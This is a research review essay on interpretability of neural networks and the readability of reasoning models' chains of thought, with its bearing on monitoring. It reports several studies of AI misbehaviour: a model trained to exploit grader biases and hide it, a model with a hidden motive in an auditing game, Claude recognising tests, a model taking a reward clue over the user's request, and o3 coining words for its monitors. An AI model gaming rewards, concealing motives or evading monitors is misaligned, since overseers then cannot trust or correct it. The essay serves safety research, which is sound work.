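Since sparse models need so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using them to study dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model and connected the two at every layer with "bridges". Each bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. Training penalised inaccurate conversions, and it also penalised the sparse model if a computation that started in one model and finished in the other gave a different output from the dense model alone.

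The researchers tested this on quotation marks. In the sparse model, they found a channel that indicates whether a single or double mark opened the quoted text. They gave both models text that opened with a double mark. Then they changed this channel as if the mark had been single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. Both tests used models with only four layers, and the researchers call the results preliminary.

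Bridges might keep the computation manageable if people need to understand only part of a model. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow range of text, such as examples of deception or refusal. They also want to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, in the hope that frontier models contain similar circuits. But they accept that capable models may do some complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

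A cheaper method leaves out the second model. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a trained weight matrix *W* with the approximate product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

This creates intermediate units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. At equal accuracy, circuits made of these units needed fewer connections than those from competing methods, and fitting the matrices took less than 1 percent as much data. The largest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, has 27 billion weights, but the researchers replaced only one of its matrices. They replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices only in GPT-2 Small, a much older and smaller model, and had to retrain the nonzero values afterwards.

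These results suggest that developers may be able to find compact circuits in a model without training it to be sparse. The neurons of ordinary models may also be more useful than researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that researchers can describe a model's computations about as sparsely with its neurons as with the features extracted by sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating mixed concepts. A compact circuit can still be hard to understand if each of its neurons responds to several things.

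Even if researchers could separate every concept in a dense model, its connections would still be mixed. Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* rewrites a one-layer model with 2.9 million weights as about 331 million direct connections between input tokens, positions, extracted features and output tokens. All of these connections pass through the same 256 dimensions, so some are side effects of the sharing. For example, the token "IN" has its strongest direct connection to the ending "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so someone who interpreted the model by its strongest connections would be misled.

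Removing the least effective 70 percent of the connections raised the loss by only 0.01, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1. But the researchers estimate that the model still has more helpful connections than weights. This would be impossible if each weight served only one connection, so sharing weights does seem to give this model capacity that it uses. A network with a separate weight for each helpful connection would have to be larger, unless researchers find a set of features that needs fewer connections.

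## Whether stronger models are harder to explain after training

A larger network has more concepts to separate and more connections to trace, which can make it harder to explain. But Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability research, expected a more complicated pattern than models becoming harder to explain with every gain in capability. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Evan Hubinger described a curve that Olah liked to draw, but warned that this was only his interpretation of Olah's beliefs.

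The curve of interpretability against model strength starts high, because people can easily read very simple models such as a linear regression. It dips for somewhat stronger models, which lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and rely on confused versions instead. With more capacity, the concepts become crisper and the curve rises again. Olah expected it to keep rising until models reached roughly human-level performance. After that, their concepts might stay crisp but become alien to people, and the curve would fall. Hubinger suspected that interpretability might not fall at this stage for people with AI assistance.

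### Tests on image classifiers

Most tests of the curve use image classifiers. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, a 2025 paper, compares two with the same architecture, one trained for longer and more accurate than the other. The less accurate network used one mop-like concept to recognise both mops and Komondors, dogs whose white coats look like mops, while the more accurate one had a concept specific to the dog. The paper also reports that smaller, less accurate networks usually scored lower on automated measures of interpretability. One measure is how similar the images that most activate a neuron are to one another.

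This fits the rising part of Olah's curve, but another network, rather than people, judged the similarity. It is also unclear whether the Komondor concept is easier to understand than "looks like a mop", which is a good concept and efficient to reuse.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that strongly activated one unit of a network and nine that barely activated it. Participants then chose which of two new images activated the unit more, so random guesses would be right half the time. The researchers tested nine networks with between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and the largest training set had 400 times as many images as the smallest.

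People were right about 80 percent of the time for all nine networks. Olah had given InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, as an example of rising interpretability because it seemed easier to understand than the older AlexNet. It was the oldest network in this experiment, and participants did no better on any of the newer ones. When participants saw synthetic images designed to activate the unit, instead of photographs, they tended to score lower on more accurate networks.

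Even the 80 percent score overstated how well people understood the units, because the two new images came from the extremes of the units' activation ranges. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose slightly less extreme images, scores dropped sharply. People had learned what activates a unit most, which is only a small part of what it does.

Besides testing single units, which often mix several concepts, the experiment did not account for how well people could do without informative images. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated part of it with almost uninformative images in place of the strongly activating ones. People still chose correctly 60 percent of the time for one network and 54 percent for another, probably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. Relative to these baselines, the network that had seemed less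 interpretable scored higher.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed a new test. They first used a sparse autoencoder to separate mixed concepts into features. Participants studied examples of a feature, then either clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image or described the feature in words. A clicking score of 50 is chance, and 100 is perfect. Agreement measures how similar people's descriptions of the same feature were.

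| Network | What it trained on | Clicking score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 |
| CLIP | Images with captions | 79.7 | 0.440 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.458 |
| SigLIP | Images with captions | 71.4 | 0.443 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.433 |

The last four are foundation models, which developers train broadly and then adapt to many tasks. All of them scored below ViT-B, a network of similar size trained only to classify labelled images. But the larger of the two ordinary classifiers scored higher than the smaller one, so size alone can't explain the difference.

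Colin and colleagues conclude that the gap is not a trade-off with capability, because interpretability had no significant correlation with performance on any of three tasks. With only six networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant, so this conclusion is too strong. On classification and segmentation, all the correlations were negative, ranging from −0.48 to −0.77. The results are compatible with either no relationship or a substantial trade-off.

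Interpretability was more closely related to whether features were active in small, well-defined parts of an image. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages such local features, and participants located its features much better than DINOv2's. Descriptions fitted both models' features about equally well, though. Participants were most confident about DINOv2, which was among the hardest to interpret, so asking people whether they understand a network is a poor test of whether they do.

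Scale doesn't reliably help with other kinds of explanation either. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) tested eleven networks with five methods, some of which highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a decision. Together, the experiments with people give little support to a steady rise in interpretability since GoogLeNet. They also can't properly test the final fall, which would require comparing systems below and above human level on the same task.

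### Two networks that draw the same skull

Training methods may matter more than capability for how hard a model is to explain. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example, comparing networks that produce exactly the same output.

Each network draws one picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. The picture is therefore a complete record of what the network does. The researchers could draw each internal neuron's activity in the same way to see how the network built up the picture.

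One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a system in which people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. A program mutated the networks behind those pictures, sometimes adding neurons, and people chose again, without anyone setting out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, to make another network reproduce the picture.

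Inside the Picbreeder network, neurons often corresponded to recognisable parts of the picture, and changing one particular weight smoothly opened the skull's mouth. The other network was a disorganised patchwork, and changing a weight usually distorted the image. Kumar and colleagues call its structure fractured, because it handles one regularity in separate pieces, and entangled, because changing one thing disturbs unrelated things. They compare it to a program full of copied and pasted code.

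The two networks give the same answer for every possible input, so in this case the readable network performs as well as the other on any measure.

The comparison is less informative about how often a readable alternative exists. Picbreeder's users chose the picture as well as the network, so a tidy network was already known to draw the skull. A tidy network might not exist for an arbitrary photograph. The users' choices probably also favoured tidiness, because a network that breaks when it mutates has few attractive offspring. Thompson suspected a similar pressure in the evolution of his electronic circuit.

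Kumar and colleagues don't claim that Picbreeder is a better training method, or that gradient descent must always produce disorder. They studied tiny networks, which they offer only as an analogy for language models. A language model has to handle far more inputs, which might force it to reuse general rules or might give its representations many more places to fracture.

A follow-up by two of the same researchers suggests that tidiness can also improve performance. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, studied why networks lose old knowledge when they train on something new. One of their examples is the V-shaped function

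y = k × |x|

where *k* is the steepness of the V. In a tidy network built by hand, one weight controls the steepness of both sides. Training on the right half alone can therefore make the whole V steeper and then restore it. An ordinary trained network has no single weight for this, so the same training may leave the left half misshapen.

Lehman and Stanley retrained networks back and forth in this way many times, then measured the error on the half they had left out. The tidy networks forgot much less, and so did Picbreeder networks in a similar test with pictures. But new data that broke the symmetry, or changed the steepness too much, could destroy the tidy structure and this advantage with it.

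Fresh networks also forgot less when trained to imitate the internal structure of tidy ones. This gives developers a reason to want readable structure even if they care only about performance. But to use the same method on a language model, they would first need a tidy language model for it to imitate.

### Splitting activations into features

People who want to understand today's language models have to work with whatever structure training has produced, and sparse autoencoders are one of their main tools. Like Steerling-8B's concept module, a sparse autoencoder splits activations into a sum of directions, each with its own strength, but it works on a finished model and learns its own dictionary of directions. The dictionary may contain millions of directions, but the autoencoder's training allows or encourages only a few to have a nonzero strength at once. For a question about the capital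 of Texas, the sum might include a direction for Texas and another for capital cities. A person or another AI model names each direction by looking at the texts that activate it most.

Anthropic's 2024 paper *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. Many of the features were abstract, and a single feature could respond to the same idea in several languages and in images. Some were related to deception, dangerous content or flattery. Researchers could also change the model's behaviour by adjusting features, which is better evidence that the model uses them than being able to give them plausible names.

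A sparse autoencoder is trained only to reproduce activations from a few directions. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the loss is just as low if nobody can understand those directions. The name given to a direction, or feature, can also be wrong, because it may fit something that usually accompanies the feature and then fail on different text. Barez and colleagues list further problems, including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that change when researchers retrain with a different random seed.

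### Tracing one answer

Attribution graphs try to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features doesn't do. They estimate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the output. To make one, researchers may first train a replacement model that imitates the original but has separate, visible features.

Šekrst and Geld describe an example from Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph indicated that a "Texas" feature became active first and then contributed to "Austin". The researchers tested this by replacing the "Texas" feature with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

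The test could have failed, so its result is good evidence for the proposed route. Like other post-hoc explanations, though, the graph describes a separate replacement model. Changing the features and watching the original model's output reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the features belong to the replacement model.

Each graph also covers only one prompt and takes a lot of human work. A company could make one for a suspicious answer, but hardly for each of the billions of answers its models give.

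### Translating activations into English

In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a method that needs much less expert interpretation. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) adapted two copies of a language model. The first turns activations from one position in a text into a short English description. The second is trained to reconstruct the activations from this description alone. The two copies train together, and the first receives more reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original activations.

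The researchers measure success by the share of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error of the guess ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean)

If always guessing the mean gives an error of 10 and using the descriptions reduces it to 3, the descriptions explain 0.7 of the variance. On three Claude models, the method explained between 0.6 and 0.8 of the variance.

That reward does not require the descriptions to be in readable English. To keep them readable, the researchers first train both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalise the first copy for moving too far from that style. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. Even with these precautions, the descriptions became steadily less readable as the tool was trained to perform better, although its purpose is to explain opaque models.

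To check the descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". At the line break, the descriptions suggested that the model was already planning to use "rabbit" as the rhyme. The researchers edited the descriptions to be about a mouse, then converted both the original and edited versions back into activations. Adding the difference between the two to the model's own activations changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

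In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the instructions contained a clue that even numbers would earn a reward. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Editing the descriptions so that even numbers earned a penalty made odd answers much more common. The edit never mentioned odd numbers, so it can't have worked just by putting the desired answer into the model's activations.

The method can also reveal things a model doesn't write. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that Claude recognised a test on 26 percent of problems in a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of the ordinary conversations examined. Making the tests more realistic tended to reduce these signs.

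Šekrst and Geld think such results prove less than they seem to, because a description can be good enough to recover activations and still be wrong about what they do. Activations that represent artificial wording or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same experiments in the same way as a belief that "this is a test". The experiments support the claim that something inside Claude distinguishes tests from ordinary use, but not the claim that it is a belief.

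Some statements in the descriptions are plainly false. When the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and a claim that appeared at several positions was more likely to be true. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar record for checking claims about what the model was thinking.

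Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found more direct evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful explanations. They trained the method on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and tested its descriptions throughout training. Every score improved at first. Later, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written or what technique the model might have used on a maths problem. Information that helps an investigator may do little to help recover the activations.

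They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods for reading activations, including this one, were no better than reading the transcript alone for predicting how a model will behave if its prompt changes.

Some of the faults look fixable. Near the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for true statements, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate. When they used that reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the main objective instead. Their version learns the range of activations compatible with a description rather than guessing a single one, which slowed the growth of invented claims on three families of open models.

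### Whether the tools keep pace

Translating activations has an advantage over hand-drawn graphs as models improve, because the translator is a copy of the model under study and becomes more capable along with it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained less of the variance for Opus 4.6 than for two smaller Claude models, but the Opus 4.6 descriptions did best on four of five tests. The three translators had different training budgets, so we can't tell from this comparison whether stronger models are easier to explain.

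Tests for hidden knowledge may also stop working on stronger models. Qwen3-8B could identify the native language of an essay's writer more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the essay, which suggested that the descriptions had revealed knowledge the model couldn't report. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essay alone. Such a test only works if asking the model directly wouldn't reveal the knowledge, so Bazzani and Mossing would need new questions for a model that strong.

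The computation required is a more immediate limit. The translator generates about 500 tokens for each position it reads, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every position in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agents often produce much longer transcripts. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations from many positions and describing them together. This helped detect a long invented passage, where the signal was present throughout, but it diluted the signal for a secret word that was visible mainly at one position.

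Investigators can miss something even when they read the right passage, because the translator works on only one layer of the network. In one experiment, Anthropic trained a model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. A translator near the middle of the network revealed that the model was motivated to exploit these biases. A translator two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the individual biases but not this motive.

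### The dispute over complete understanding

Hubinger reports that Olah imagined turning a whole network back into code that people could understand. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but it would be faithful to the network. Olah was optimistic because networks seem to learn meaningful features, so people willing to inspect every neuron could eventually understand them all. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has described Olah as one of the first to attempt such a systematic programme, when most people thought it impossible.

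*The limited upside of interpretability*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that large networks are more like living organisms than computer programs. Biologists can make useful but narrow predictions about an animal without a complete account of its cells. If networks are similar, a simplified account of one could be reliable about a few things but would not give researchers guarantees about everything.

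People can understand code that is too long to hold in their heads if they can study its parts separately, as they can with Linux and most other engineered systems. But faithful code for a fractured network could contain hundreds of versions of the same function, each with side effects on the others. Olah's project is therefore much more realistic if large models are closer to the Picbreeder skull than to its copy, and we can't tell which they resemble from the evidence on small networks. AI systems could do much of the reading, but people would then have to trust their summaries.

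Barez and colleagues distinguish this ambitious kind of interpretability from a pragmatic kind meant to help with particular safety tasks. Supporters of the pragmatic kind can accept that no tool will prove that a model is honest, since no other method can either. They need tools that find problems often enough to be worth using.

One way to measure this is an auditing game, which Olah's team was already using in 2019. One researcher secretly alters a model, and another tries to work out what changed. In Anthropic's recent version, the altered model had a hidden motive and the investigator was an AI agent without access to the training data. The agent found the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts when it could read translated activations, and in less than 3 percent with other tools. The translated activations clearly helped, but an investigator that misses the problem at least 85 percent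 of the time can't certify that a model is safe.

A tool this unreliable can still be useful when people know that something is wrong. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translated activations suggested that the model took the user to be a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led researchers to look for a particular mistake in the training data, and they found that someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

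## Whether reinforcement learning makes written reasoning unreadable

Reading a chain of thought takes much less computation than translating activations, if the model writes in a language people know. Reasoning models usually start out doing so, but OpenAI's o3 came to write phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning.

### Why the language could change

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that outcome-based reinforcement learning sets no limit on how far a model can move from human language. A model's expected reward on a problem is the chance that it ends with the right answer, added up over everything it might write first:

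expected reward = sum over all chains of thought of (chance of writing that chain × chance of the right answer after it)

When reinforcement learning rewards only the final answer, clear English and gibberish earn the same reward if they lead to the right answer equally often. When a model trains on worked examples instead, the loss covers every word of the reasoning, and Sullivan and Koller prove that this keeps drift below a fixed limit.

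The proof shows only that drift can happen. One possible cause is that developers pay for every token, so they often penalise long reasoning, which encourages models to drop words and abbreviate.

Chance is another. DeepSeek's training method samples 16 attempts at each question and compares each one with the rest:

score = (reward − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each of those scores 1.73 and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training then makes everything in the right attempts more likely, including any phrase that had no effect on the answer. Such a phrase should turn up just as often in wrong attempts, so the effects roughly cancel over many questions. But if the phrase becomes more common by chance, the reward doesn't make it less common again.

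Sullivan and Koller suspect that the difficulty of the task matters most. If a model can already solve a problem sometimes, training only has to make it do so more often, and the model can keep its usual language. If it can't, it has to discover new behaviour, and it may start using words in new ways as it does. In their experiments on such tasks, the models' language drifted more under reinforcement learning than when they trained on examples. For instance, a small Llama model they trained on school maths problems wrote about the cost of a dog when the problem was about the cost of grooming it.

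### Mixed languages at DeepSeek

The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to a pure test of outcome-based training with R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It skipped the usual worked examples and rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning between the right tags. It placed no other constraint on what the model wrote. The model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 percent to 77.9 percent.

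The language of R1-Zero's reasoning also changed during training. The word "wait" hardly appeared at first but became very common after about 8,000 steps, usually where the model went back to check something. People can follow that easily. However, R1-Zero also mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought, and DeepSeek found its reasoning hard to read.

For the next model, R1, DeepSeek started with thousands of readable worked examples and added another reward:

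language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

A chain of thought with 950 English words and 50 Chinese ones earns a language-consistency reward of 0.95. DeepSeek tested this reward on a much smaller model, with 7 billion weights. Without it, the model's language became steadily less consistent during training. With it, the language stayed consistent, maths scores were about the same, and coding scores were slightly worse.

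This is good evidence that outcome-based training can make a model mix languages more, since the small model had started from the same readable examples as R1. But the reward depends only on which language each word belongs to, so an unreadable string of English words like "Disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" would still receive the full reward.

A model that mixes languages isn't necessarily developing a private code, since bilingual people often switch languages too. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025) found that, as reinforcement learning progresses, models asked to reason in less common languages revert to whichever language dominated their original training text. This makes the reasoning harder for some users to read, but the drift is towards ordinary human writing.

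### Ordinary words in unclear senses

The problem with o3 is different, because most of its odd words are English. Bronson Schoen, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, has had unusual access to o3's reasoning. Schoen and colleagues compared how often words appeared there and in ordinary web text. On graduate-level science questions, "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times more frequent in o3's reasoning. "Vantage", "marinade" and "illusions" were also unusually common.

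According to *人类，越来越难理解AI* (Techno 之王, 2026), Schoen estimated on a podcast that such words have close to their normal English meaning about a third of the time. The rest of the time, their meaning is too vague to determine. "Craft" is one of the clearer ones and tends to appear when the model moves from its private reasoning to writing the answer.

Some words also changed meaning during training. In OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya examined saved copies of o3 from before its safety training. Early copies rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later copies used them more often, and increasingly to mean whatever was grading or monitoring the model. "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, came to mean almost anything related to safety or evaluation. In five tests, the model used it more often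 than "OpenAI".

These shifts are a bigger problem for monitoring than obvious nonsense. A reader who sees "disclaim illusions" knows that something is wrong, but "the watchers may check this" looks like part of the story in the prompt. The researchers had to read a lot of text by hand before they noticed the pattern.

The repetitive loops seem to have a separate origin. They were much less extreme in the copies from before OpenAI's safety training, which included supervised examples of reasoning and appears to have made the loops worse. So training directly on a chain of thought doesn't always make it more readable. Sullivan and Koller's limit on drift under supervised training still holds, but it can evidently be too loose to keep the reasoning readable.

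Later OpenAI models differ in how much unusual language their reasoning contains. Published excerpts of GPT-5's reasoning contain some of the same vocabulary as o3's, and one includes the line "Ear illusions." About 0.016 percent of GPT-5's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin script, compared with 0.012 percent for a version of GPT-5.2 and 0.55 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. Many of the words in non-Latin script made sense in context, and they were more common when the model was stuck in a loop.

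### Whether the odd language helps

If unreadable reasoning works better, developers will have to give something up to keep reasoning readable. Abbreviations seem the most likely example of this. DeepSeek V3.2, which its developers trained with a length penalty, writes more tersely the longer it reasons. On puzzles about the order of events named after animals, it starts in nearly complete sentences, then drops verbs and the spaces after commas, and shortens "Dog" to "Dg" and "Fish" to "Fs".

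These abbreviations don't save tokens, though. "Dog" and "Fish" each take one token, while "Dg" and "Fs" take two. One passage of the model's shorthand took 92 tokens, but only 89 with the words written out. Chinese phrases in such reasoning sometimes contain a wrong character that sounds the same as the right one, a mistake people make when typing on a phonetic keyboard. A model has no keyboard, so it most likely learned the mistake from people's hurried notes. An efficient new code would probably not include such mistakes or abbreviations that take more tokens than the full words.

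Length penalties can also do little damage in small experiments. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Qwen3-4B kept its accuracy on a maths competition while training with a length penalty, and that its reasoning did not collapse.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) seemed to provide stronger evidence that unreadable text is useful. R1, R1-Zero and another open model, QwQ, often wrote random words and stray characters before returning to a coherent answer. When Jose removed the unreadable parts, accuracy fell considerably.

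The results for R1 turned out to depend on which company was running the model. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, repeated the experiment with Jose's own code but a different provider. Both versions put 100 science questions to R1 three times each and had GPT-4o rate the reasoning, with higher scores for less readable text:

| | Original provider | New provider |
|---|---|---|
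| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

GPT-4o rated the remaining answers partly correct. With the new provider, no chain of thought scored above 5. On the questions where the original reasoning had been least readable, 78 percent of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent of the new provider's. The original provider had probably set the model up badly, which made its reasoning less readable and its answers less accurate.

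Jose accepted this and said the paper had not properly supported some of its claims, but pointed out that unreadable reasoning could still help a model more than no reasoning, even if clear reasoning would help it most. The comparison of providers can't show whether it does, and the test that removed the unreadable parts may have had the same faulty set-up.

Sullivan and Koller give a correct mathematical proof that developers can't limit drift without limiting reward, but much of the result comes from how they define drift. Their measure compares the model with people on the reasoning and the answer together, so it counts giving better answers as drift.

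Suppose people get a problem right 60 percent of the time. A model writes exactly the reasoning that people write, but gets the answer right 99 percent of the time. By this measure its drift is at least

0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.01) ≈ 1.17

At 99.9 percent accuracy it is at least 2.09, and it rises without limit as accuracy approaches 100 percent, even though the wording of the reasoning stays the same.

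Sullivan and Koller anticipate this objection. They argue that if people usually reason their way to a wrong answer, a model that writes the same reasoning and then answers correctly must be using the words in a different sense. But the model might instead be ignoring what it wrote, or it might write a correct argument in plain English that few people would have thought of. Mathematicians do this when they solve an open problem, and other mathematicians can still read the proof. Sullivan and Koller also say they haven't established how much drift a practical level of performance requires, which is what matters to a developer.

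### The dispute over what is normal

Researchers argued in 2026 about whether o3 is a preview of other models or a one-off. Schoen thinks that outcome-based training makes the meanings of words drift unless a developer acts to prevent it. Schoen compares the result to notes typed quickly on a phone, not to an alien language. The notes are still in English, but nobody else can use them.

On this view, other developers' models write clear reasoning mostly because the developers trained that reasoning directly. DeepSeek trained R1 on readable examples and rewarded it for using language consistently. Anthropic used to reward Claude's reasoning directly, and later trained newer Claude models on reasoning written by older ones.

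nostalgebraist thinks o3 is the exception. Reasoning from Google, xAI, Alibaba and several other developers is much closer to ordinary English, although some of their models are more capable than o3 and probably had more reinforcement learning. If drift grew with capability or with the amount of training, these models should be harder to read. nostalgebraist suggests that a model's starting point may matter more, because training that begins with clear reasoning can keep improving it without leaving ordinary language. Others on this side see the odd words as faults that bring no benefit, and expect OpenAI to get rid of them.

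Schoen's view implies that word meanings will gradually shift during a long training run that starts from readable text and never rewards or penalises the reasoning. If o3 was instead an accident, most such runs should stay readable, and any odd vocabulary should differ between developers and fade as methods improve.

Most of the public evidence fits both accounts. Claude, Gemini and Grok might write clearly because their developers trained them to, or because clear writing survives ordinary training, and outsiders rarely know enough about the training to say which. GPT-5 resembles o3, but OpenAI may have trained it on o3's reasoning, in which case the two models aren't independent evidence. DeepSeek's language reward reduced performance only slightly, which fits either account because penalising mixed language would also penalise shorthand that bilingual people use.

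nostalgebraist complains that this makes Schoen's position impossible to refute. An unreadable model counts in its favour, and Schoen can put a readable one down to some undisclosed intervention. The complaint is fair when the argument is about finished models. It is less fair to the claim itself, which any developer could test by publishing saved copies from a run in which the reasoning never affected the reward.

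The closest examples of such a run partly support both sides. DeepSeek's small model mixed languages more as training continued, and words changed meaning in the copies of o3 from before safety training, so some drift without intervention looks likely. But nostalgebraist finds even R1-Zero far more readable than o3, which is hard to explain if outcome-based training alone produces o3's vocabulary. Sullivan and Koller also found that separate runs from the same model, on the same data, drifted in different ways. That looks more like random drift than progress towards one especially efficient way of writing. Random drift would also make monitoring harder, because a model that monitors another might not understand it even after training on the same tasks.

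### What happens to monitoring during training

Julian H, RohanS and colleagues point out in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility* that chain-of-thought monitoring can be a core part of AI safety only if gains in capability don't make reasoning much harder to monitor. Experiments on small models suggest that reinforcement learning can make reasoning easier to monitor, at least at first.

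*Monitorability as a Free Gift* followed two small reasoning models through 800 steps of training. The researchers gave the models questions with added hints, and checked whether a larger model could tell from the reasoning when a hint had changed the answer. Their score multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 percent and clears 90 percent scores 0.72. The table gives the average gain in this score with different training data:

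| Training data | Best gain, steps 0–300 | Further gain, steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The early gains are probably slightly overstated, since each is the best of several noisy measurements. Even so, most of the improvement came early, and maths training later undid some of it. The type of data mattered a lot. Models first trained on other subjects became easier to monitor after 600 more steps on instruction-following problems, which reward a model for meeting stated requirements. The larger model's best score rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

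Whether better performance went with reasoning that was easier or harder to monitor depended on the model and the subject. Gains in monitorability seemed to come from models becoming more predictable and paying more attention to the prompt. There was little sign that their answers had come to depend more on their written reasoning.

These results don't contradict the evidence of drift in o3. The experiments measured whether the reasoning revealed the influence of a hint, and a model could become more open about hints while its vocabulary got stranger. Both models were also tiny by current standards, and 800 steps is a short run compared with the 10,400 DeepSeek used for R1-Zero.

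Other experiments confirm that the details of training matter. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* compared two ways of preparing a language model to play chess before reinforcement learning. A model that first learned to name the best move directly later wrote reasoning that didn't match the move it chose. When the model first learned from sequences of several moves, its reasoning matched its moves and it played about as well. This result concerns the faithfulness of the reasoning rather than its language, but it supports nostalgebraist's point that a good starting point can survive training with little loss of performance. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that reasoning becomes harder to monitor when training rewards something other than what the developers wanted.

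### Reasoning that a weaker model can use

All of this leaves open how useful a chain of thought is to a reader who is less capable than its writer, and as models improve, more of their monitors will be in that position. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured this by showing weaker models part of a stronger model's reasoning and asking them to finish the problem. They used about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models, on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. A stronger model scores well if the weaker ones often get the right answer, averaged over short and long extracts. Here are seven of the 12:

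| Model | Own accuracy | Rank for usefulness to weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 81% | 11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 76% | 9 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 70% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 3 |
| Magistral-Small | 62% | 12 |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 58% | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49% | 7 |

Roytburg and colleagues report a correlation of −0.39 between a model's accuracy and how useful its reasoning is to weaker models, and conclude that the best-performing models rank lowest for usefulness. That is true of GPT-OSS-120B but not of Kimi-K2-Thinking, which came third for accuracy and first for usefulness. Across the overall ranks of the 12 models, the correlation is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance. The evidence for a general trade-off is therefore weak, although the differences between individual models are stable. The ranking hardly changed when the researchers used different weaker models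 or left out the parts of the reasoning that already contained the answer.

The measure also predicted how well weak monitors could check reasoning in maths and logic, but it was less predictive for questions that depend on facts. The study left out the leading closed models because their developers show users only summaries of the reasoning, so it doesn't establish where o3 would rank.

A model can score low without using strange language, because a chain of thought in perfect English can still skip a step that its reader needs. The models with the shortest reasoning tended to be less helpful than those with the longest. GPT-OSS-120B may write less because it can do more of the reasoning internally, and rewarding plain English would not restore the missing steps.

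## How much models can do without writing their reasoning down

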